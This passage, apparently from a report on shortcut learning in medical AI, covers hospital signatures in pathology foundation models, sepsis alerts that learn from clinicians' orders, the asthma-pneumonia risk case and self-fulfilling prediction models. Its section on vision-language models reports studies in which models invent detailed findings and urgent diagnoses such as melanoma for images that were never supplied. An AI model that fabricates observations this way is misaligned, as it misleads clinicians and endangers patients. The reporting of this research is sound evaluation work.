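Here N_c is the total number of patients with biomarker status c, and n_ck is the number of them in fold k. Each hospital must go into exactly one fold. In 32 of 58 prediction tasks, the balance was as good as in ordinary cross-validation. Serious imbalances remained in seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals contributed slides.

Keeping each hospital's slides in a single fold, called preserved-site cross-validation, lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, and by as much as 0.291. Models appeared able to predict 56 of the 58 features under ordinary cross-validation, but 20 of those 56 were no longer significantly detectable under the preserved-site method. Some of the decline may reflect real differences between the hospitals' patients, but either way, the ordinary figures overstated how well the models would perform at a new hospital.

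### Foundation models still recognise the hospital

Many developers now build their predictors on pathology foundation models such as TITAN, which are networks trained on large slide collections to produce a general numerical description of tissue. If that description encodes which hospital a slide came from, every predictor built on it can use the hospital as a shortcut.

*Biased data, biased AI*, from 2023, had already found signs of this when it compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Descriptions from the network trained on everyday objects revealed a slide's institution with 70% accuracy, and those from the network trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so with over 86% accuracy. Training on cancer therefore hadn't removed the information about the institution.

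In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) found that all ten foundation models they tested strongly represented the medical centre. Predictors could identify the centre more accurately than the tissue or cancer type, and their errors on cancer type were traceable to images of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that predictors identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models. It also summarises a study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, who found that none was fully robust to differences between centres. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. Correcting both the slides' colours and the models' descriptions of the slides didn't eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

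Larger models may not solve the problem. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with older networks under eleven realistic changes to the images. The foundation models were consistently more robust, but medium-sized ones did as well as larger ones or better.

Other researchers are trying to repair existing models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten of them and measures the effect on images from 34 medical centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched images of the same tissue so that a model can learn which differences come only from the stain or scanner. *HERO* (2026) notes that current evaluations measure robustness on small tiles. A doctor would act on a prediction for the whole slide, and researchers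 have not yet measured how robust such predictions are across institutions in real clinical tasks.

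## Sepsis alerts and pneumonia risk scores learned from clinicians' actions

A health record consists largely of what a hospital's staff thought and did, so it reflects the hospital much more strongly than a tissue slide does. It lists the tests doctors ordered, the drugs nurses gave and the time of each. Developers use these records to predict illness, but some of the most predictive entries exist only because a doctor already suspected the illness.

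This is a particular problem for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the patient's organs. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, measure lactate (a chemical that often rises in severe illness) and start antibiotics and fluids. These orders often come before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A model that receives these orders as inputs can predict sepsis from the doctor's suspicion, even if it detects nothing the doctor has missed.

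### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Epic trained it on pooled records from three healthcare organisations, and its inputs included antibiotics.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported.

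Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A correction, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021), changes the number needed to evaluate from 15 to 8, so doctors would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Approximate values for the other measures follow from these figures. The model flagged about 7,200 stays, or 19% of the total, including about 900 of the 2,700 with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was about 12.5%, its specificity about 82% and its accuracy about 79%. A program that flagged nobody would have been 93% accurate.

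Epic disputed the study, and the two sides defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but its definition, based on billing codes alone, is imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay without showing when it began. A developer who relies on them may count a high score that came after the diagnosis as a correct prediction.

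### Performance before doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much such timing matters. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score within a set period and varied only when that period ended. The hospital's alert cut-off was a score of 6.

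The specificities below follow from the other figures and are approximate.

| Scores counted until | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | 79% |
| The patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 78% |
| A doctor first ordered cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 81% |

Specificity hardly changes, so it doesn't reveal the problem. When only scores from before a doctor acted are counted, the model flagged 20% of the patients with sepsis and about 19% of those without it. Flagging patients at random would give the same positive predictive value of 5%.

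The period before doctors act matters because, in 85% of the stays with sepsis, they placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture order, and least, to 0.61, when they counted only scores from before the order for fluids. They suggest that a doctor who orders cultures may already strongly suspect sepsis. This fault is called label leakage because information about the answer leaks into the model's inputs.

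Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier scores are also based on less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Since this model lost 0.09 even though it had no access to doctors' orders, much of the Epic model's loss of 0.15 may also come from having less data.

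Taking each patient's highest score may have lowered the AUROC further. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis could contribute scores until discharge if nobody ordered any of the listed tests or treatments. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, which might be why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5.

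Whatever the cause, the model gave no useful warning before a doctor acted. Kamran and colleagues also cite Burgin and colleagues, who found that patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the model.

### The second version

Epic had already released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which it trained on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can adjust this version to its own past records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the inputs still include medication and procedures, so the model's predictions could in principle still depend on what doctors have already done.

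*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. It set the cut-off separately for each system to give 60% sensitivity.

| Health system | Cut-off | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC before the sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors acted |
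|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 94% | 25% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 96% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and counting only scores from before doctors acted lowered its AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. The result of 0.47 therefore shouldn't be used to judge the second version. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

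One reason to be cautious about the new figures is that they exclude patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then. The researchers left these patients out because Epic advises against using their scores in that hour. This removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The label also depends on what doctors do. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. A program that flagged everyone who had both would have a sensitivity of 100% by definition, even if some patients had sepsis that nobody recognised, because they would be counted as not having it. An alert could even create a case by prompting a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common after the switch to the new version. That is only partly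 reassuring, because all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts.

Sepsis-3 may also mark the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. At Emory, the median correct alert came only 1.9 hours before the patient met it. If those eight cases are typical, many alerts that count as early would come after the time when a doctor reading the same record would have started treatment.

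### One result per stay or one per score

All of these figures are calculated with each hospital stay as one case, although the model produces a new score every few minutes. If a model scores 100 patients without sepsis once an hour for 24 hours, and 20 of them each have one score above the cut-off, specificity is 80% when counted by patient but 99.2% (2,380/2,400) when counted by score.

The University of Michigan results in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The model and cut-off are the same in every row.

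| Unit of evaluation | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stay | 0.82 | 60% | 83% | 13% |
| Each score, with sepsis in the next 4 hours | 0.75 | 25% | 96% | 2% |
| Each score, with sepsis in the next 12 hours | 0.75 | 22% | 96% | 3% |
| Each score, with sepsis later in the stay | 0.72 | 19% | 96% | 13% |

Specificity rises to 96% because patients without sepsis contribute many low scores. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but only one in 69 scores above the cut-off came within four hours of sepsis, so a nurse who had to respond to every high score would find that nearly all were false alarms.

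Counting by stay also makes specificity depend on how long patients remain in hospital. If each score had a 1% chance of being a false alarm, independently of the others, a patient with 11 scores (the median at MetroHealth) would have a 90% chance of avoiding one, and a patient with 93 (the median at Michigan) would have a 39% chance. Real scores from one patient are closely related, so the effect is much smaller, but it may partly explain why specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan.

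Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger gap in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The second version was running there without local adjustment, and staff did not see its scores. Its AUROC was 0.86 when calculated by stay and 0.62 when calculated by score. The calculation by stay used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore left out false alarms more than eight hours before sepsis. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

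For the calculation by score, the researchers took the highest score from the past two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results. This is stricter than pooling scores from all hours. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and high scores were most common in the first two. In pooled data, a model can raise its AUROC merely by giving higher scores to new arrivals, much as the pneumonia network gained from identifying the hospital.

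Hospitals often mute alerts for a few hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC by score fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute the alert that would have come just before sepsis begins. The simulation may underestimate how useful the remaining alerts are, since a doctor who has responded to an early alert might watch the patient more closely.

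Counting by stay doesn't always give a better figure. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied a model trained on American intensive care records to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly score and about the same when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.61 when they used a single score from a fixed number of hours before sepsis. Readers therefore can't convert one kind of figure into another, and can compare two models only if the researchers counted in the same way.

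### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

Doctors' orders can reveal an outcome, as with sepsis, but treatment can also change it. A model may then learn that a dangerous condition is safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

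Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. But another method that produced written rules learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team asked its doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

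Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients die overall, but among those who also have asthma, 20% would die at home and only 5% die in intensive care. If hospitals send all patients with asthma to intensive care, the records will show a 5% death rate for them, and a model will learn to predict 5%.

A random split can't expose this error. The held-back patients with asthma also went to intensive care and also died at a rate of 5%, so the prediction is correct for them. Data from another hospital, even one with different patients and equipment, would reveal the error only if that hospital treated patients with asthma differently. But if doctors used the model to decide whom to send home, they would send home the patients with asthma, and 200 in every 1,000 would die instead of 50.

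The model accurately estimates the risk of death under the care that such patients usually receive, but the doctors' decision depends on the risk without that care. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls a similar model good for health insurers but says that it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

### How a readable model exposed the error

The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The logistic regression model had learned the same relation, but its weight for asthma was visible, so they could change it. They could have corrected a neural network too, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned similar errors that nobody could see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive intensive treatment, and a network could then associate pregnancy with lower risk.

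Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project with a method that is both readable and accurate. They had 14,199 patients with 46 recorded features, and 10.9% of the patients had died. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the method can take the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature, such as age, contributes at each value. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. The model had 56 of these terms, so a doctor could look through all of them. Its AUROC on held-out patients was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to interpret.

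The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and the researchers could set that term to zero or redraw it by hand. In other curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients receive earlier or more intensive care. The predicted risk was also lower if nobody had measured a patient's blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

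Inspecting the model helps only if the reader recognises an error. Asthma stood out because doctors know it is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, but chest pain is harder to judge, and the researchers wanted to investigate it before removing the term. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less safe than editing the finished model, because the retrained model could learn part of the same error from other features, such as wheezing.

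The repair will probably lower the model's measured accuracy, because patients with asthma die less often in the held-back data. As with the two-hospital rule, a developer who chose between the versions by test results would probably keep the unrepaired version, which is the dangerous one.

### Models that change the outcomes they predict

The team found the asthma rule before any hospital used the model. If one had, the error might have appeared in its later records, because more patients with asthma would have died than the model predicted. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves.

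In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with terminal cancer to relieve their symptoms, but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients predicted to survive that long. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so these are the patients the treatment was helping.

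Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 would survive if all received radiotherapy and 20 if none did. The model predicts survival for everyone with a slow-growing tumour and death for everyone else. Survival is the positive outcome, so specificity is the share of deaths that the model predicted.

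| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 110 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 78% |
| Specificity | 67% | 73% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

When the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, twenty more people die and every measure of the model improves, because its prediction that these patients will die becomes more accurate.

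Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC is at least as high after a hospital starts using it as before. They prove when this happens in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature that splits patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUROC can't fall. In this setting, a change in AUROC indicates whether the model helped or harmed patients, but whether a rise means help or harm depends on the earlier policy and on what the model predicts.

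| The model predicts | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, and doctors treat those likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, and doctors treat those likely to have it | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, and doctors treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, and doctors treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

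The last row shows the most familiar kind of success, in which a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, doctors treat them, and fewer have one. The model's AUROC falls because the flagged patients' outcomes now resemble those of other patients. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might switch off the model even though it was saving lives.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted probability of 40% have the outcome. Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model learned that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive and now only 20% do. But a model also loses its calibration when doctors use it to prevent heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has not changed anyone's outcome.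 Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

Retraining on newer records can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Some stem-cell transplant patients fall below this limit, and their survival gets worse without the machine. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of these patients receives the treatment.

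Most hospitals don't fit the simple setting, since doctors already treat some patients and not others, and models use many features. The table therefore doesn't apply directly to sepsis alerts. In a preprint of the same title, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) nevertheless suggest that benefit to patients is one possible reason for a low AUROC such as the one Wong and colleagues found in 2021. Such benefit is unlikely to explain the 2021 result, because that study left out stays in which the model could have triggered an alert, according to Kamran and colleagues. To measure whether a model helps, the preprint recommends giving it to some caregivers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

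## General-purpose models that answer medical image questions without the image

The models in the cases so far each learned one kind of task from labelled patient data. Vision-language models are more general. They combine a language model with an image encoder and can answer questions about almost any picture, including an X-ray or a photograph of a mole. Developers usually test them on medical question sets and report accuracy as the main result. Each question comes with one or more images, and the model answers yes or no or picks one of several options. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions about radiology images, MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 questions with five options each, and two other sets reuse picture quizzes from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA.

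The wording of a question and its options can reveal the answer. If the correct option is longer and more precise than the wrong ones, a model can find it by length. A model can also pick the diagnosis that most often goes with the symptoms in the text. Like the corner marker in the two-hospital X-rays, these cues also occur in held-back questions from the same collection.

Unlike the hospital's marker, these cues lie outside the image, so a tester can remove the image and leave them in place. Some of the text is legitimate evidence, since doctors also use a patient's history, but the list of options is not, because doctors in a clinic don't get a list of five diagnoses that is certain to include the right one. Developers also train these models on much of the public internet, so the training data may already contain the test questions and their answers. Such overlap would break the independence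 between training and test data, as happens when one person's recordings appear in both sets.

### Cues in the wording and the options

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such cues in six medical question sets with 7,706 questions. They withheld parts of each question and averaged accuracy across 13 configurations of openly available models.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
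|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

They also trained a separate program to guess the answer from the options, some features derived from them and the name of the question set. It answered 51.7% of the JAMA questions correctly, compared with the 25.0% expected by chance.

To test whether models use particular cues in the answer options, Wang and colleagues rewrote options and compared the models' answers to the original and rewritten questions. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest. Evening out the lengths lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This is consistent with a bias toward longer options, although the new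 wording may also have made the wrong options more plausible. Removing conspicuous words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing cues of location or direction lowered it by 4.8 points.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, a March 2026 preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models about images that did not exist. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these. There were 12 in all, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. GPT-5 judged the responses, and the researchers counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

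All the current models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with textbook details. The models produced fewer mirages in the companies' consumer apps than when accessed directly, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers stated in a message that it had one attachment.

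Asadi and colleagues tested only Gemini-3-Pro for the bias towards urgent diagnoses. They asked it for a final diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of non-existent image, namely a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and photograph of a mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent single results, but overall the model named a disease far more often. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

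The prompt contained a false reference to an attachment and a demand for a diagnosis. Because the experiment included no real images, it can't show how the model's diagnoses change when an image is present. Answering without an image is still dangerous. If a photograph of a harmless mole fails to upload and the model answers "melanoma", a specificity calculated from successfully uploaded photographs would not include that false positive.

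### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues next ran four models on six question sets, three of them medical, with and without the images. They divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. It averaged 70–80% for the models and ranged from 60% to 99% across the question sets. The medical sets were towards the upper end of that range.

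The mirage score includes correct guesses. On yes-or-no questions such as those in VQA-RAD, a model that scores 70% with images and tosses a coin without them has a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting chance from both figures gives a fairer measure for questions with K options:

Share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − 1/K) / (accuracy with images − 1/K)

The paper gives enough detail to calculate this for three models on MedXpertQA-MM, where K is 5.

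| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding images in every pairing of model and question set. By these figures, the claim is false for Gemini-3-Pro, which gained 39.9 points from the images.

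*AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), an unsigned blog post, replies that the results are evidence about the question sets, not about the models' ability to interpret images. That seems right, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. The post also predicts that the problem will grow as language models improve. But on all three question sets for which Asadi and colleagues give counts, Gemini-3-Pro answered fewer questions correctly without images than the older Gemini-2.5-Pro.

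The closest parallel to a hospital shortcut is a small text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA dataset, without the X-rays. On held-out ReXVQA questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model had trained on questions from the same source, the comparison is weak evidence of who reads X-rays better, but it shows that a model can score high on held-out ReXVQA questions without seeing any X-rays.

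The wording of the prompt in an image-removal test can also affect a model's score. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Developers who ask a model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the two prompts lead models to answer in different ways, but they did not examine the models' internal workings.

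B-Clean, a proposed remedy, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 514 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions and 240 of 1,042 about microscope images. The filter also removes many sound questions because models sometimes guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% (1 − 0.8³) of the questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On the remaining microscope questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected by chance. B-Clean scores therefore probably understate how well models interpret images.

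The same caution applies to the 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues selected and repaired to make a harder set. Models scored only 26.6% on these questions with images and 5.2% without. The score without images is far below chance, which suggests that the selection favoured questions these models get wrong.

### The Microsoft stress tests

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research had already tested six models in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). They first removed the images from 743 NEJM and 1,141 JAMA questions. The table leaves out DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly with or without images.

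| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Clinicians who reviewed the question sets judged that the text is enough to answer most JAMA questions. The models may therefore have reached their high JAMA scores without images by reasoning from the case history rather than by using shortcuts.

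Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image, many of which consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" They then either shuffled the answer options or replaced wrong ones with options from other questions. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy without the image, then with it.

| Options | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
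|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 / 66 | 37 / 67 | 38 / 62 | 34 / 59 | 3 / 46 |
| Reordered | 32 / 71 | 33 / 70 | 31 / 64 | 34 / 55 | 1 / 47 |
| One wrong option now "Unknown" | 43 / 72 | 46 / 70 | 34 / 67 | 42 / 61 | 5 / 54 |
| One wrong option replaced | 33 / 70 | 39 / 72 | 30 / 69 | 37 / 62 | 2 / 50 |
| Two replaced | 29 / 74 | 35 / 74 | 27 / 71 | 33 / 69 | 2 / 54 |
| Three replaced | 24 / 86 | 27 / 82 | 21 / 81 | 25 / 74 | 0 / 65 |
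| All four replaced | 20 / 91 | 17 / 93 | 20 / 89 | 17 / 85 | 2 / 84 |

Without the image, every model except GPT-4o scored well above the 20% expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 3% because it often refused to answer, which is the better behaviour even though refusing lowers the score. "Unknown" would also be a sensible answer without an image, but four of the five models scored higher when that option was available, so those four can't have chosen it often.

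The effect of reordering is less certain than Gu and colleagues suggest. GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly, which could be chance, and o4-mini's score did not change.

Replacing the wrong options had a larger effect. Accuracy without the image fell to about chance once all four wrong options came from other questions. The models had apparently been using the original combination of options, either because the question was in their training data or because the wrong options made the right one easier to guess. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

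With the image, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy to 91%. Gu and colleagues attribute the rise to easier elimination, since the new options were unrelated to the image. But a model must use the image to eliminate options for that reason. GPT-5 scored 20% on the same options without the image, which is strong evidence that it used the image when it had it.

In a further test, they took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a previously wrong option correct.

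| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues attribute the drops to reliance on memorised links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images, which they found through an internet search, may be harder to interpret. The scores also show that the models responded to the image. If GPT-5 had ignored it and repeated its original answers, at least 83.3% of them would now have been wrong, giving a score of at most 16.7%. Its score of 51.7% therefore suggests that it used the new image in many cases but not in others.

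### What models do when the image is there

Testing a model without the image can show that it is able to answer from the text alone, but not that it does so when it has the image too. GPT-5 answered 67.6% of the NEJM questions correctly without the images, but it might still examine every image it receives, or it might examine images only when the text is not enough.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the image on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which ask whether a chest X-ray shows a given finding. For the questions about findings, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite one, and measured what share of the model's correct answers changed. A perfect reader would change none in the first case and all in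 the second. The difference between the two shares equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays, so it is zero for a model that ignores the image.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
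| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |

The first three models use the image, but when a new X-ray made their correct answers wrong, they still gave the same answers about half the time. Mistral's answers changed almost as often when they should have stayed the same. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

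Accuracy hid this because it depended on how many of the correct answers were "yes". A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% overall, more than Mistral or LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, but a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. It scored 46.4% on questions where yes and no were nearly balanced. In a balanced sample of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

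In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) measured how much the wording of each VQA-RAD question raised the probability of the correct answer when MedGemma had no image. This measure predicted which questions MedGemma would answer confidently and correctly with the image, with an AUROC of 0.68. The link is modest, and some questions may be easy with or without the image.

Most of these results concern models from 2025 or smaller open models and may not hold for the strongest current systems. Wang and colleagues evaluated no closed model newer than GPT-5.4, and used the later GPT-5.6 Sol only to generate control questions and analyse errors.

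Developers can also train models to decline to answer when an image is missing or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that such training lowered the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The training eliminated mirages for blank images, and most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The trained models also declined to answer some questions with valid images.

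## Tests that can be run on stored data before use

Taking the images out of a question set requires no new patients. Neither do most of the tests that exposed shortcuts in X-rays, tissue slides and health records, so a developer or hospital can run them on stored data before a model affects anyone's care. The order of work matters, because a mistake in an early step can spoil the later ones:

1. State the intended use. Write down which patients the model will assess, at what point in their care, what information will exist by then and what doctors will do with the result.
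2. Choose the split to match that use. A model for new patients needs a split by person, a model for next year's patients a split by date, and a model for other hospitals a split that holds back whole hospitals.
3. Measure sensitivity and specificity in subgroups, including those that treatment creates, such as patients with and without a chest drain.
4. Test the cues that someone already suspects. Nuisance-only baselines, G-AUDIT, perturbation tests, matching, negative controls and stratified permutation tests all belong here.
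5. Search for cues that nobody suspects.

Before the third step, the developer should fix the cut-off, write down the subgroups and set aside part of the data. Any search will find some subgroups that look bad by chance, and the developer can tell which gaps are real only by testing them on patients left out of the search.

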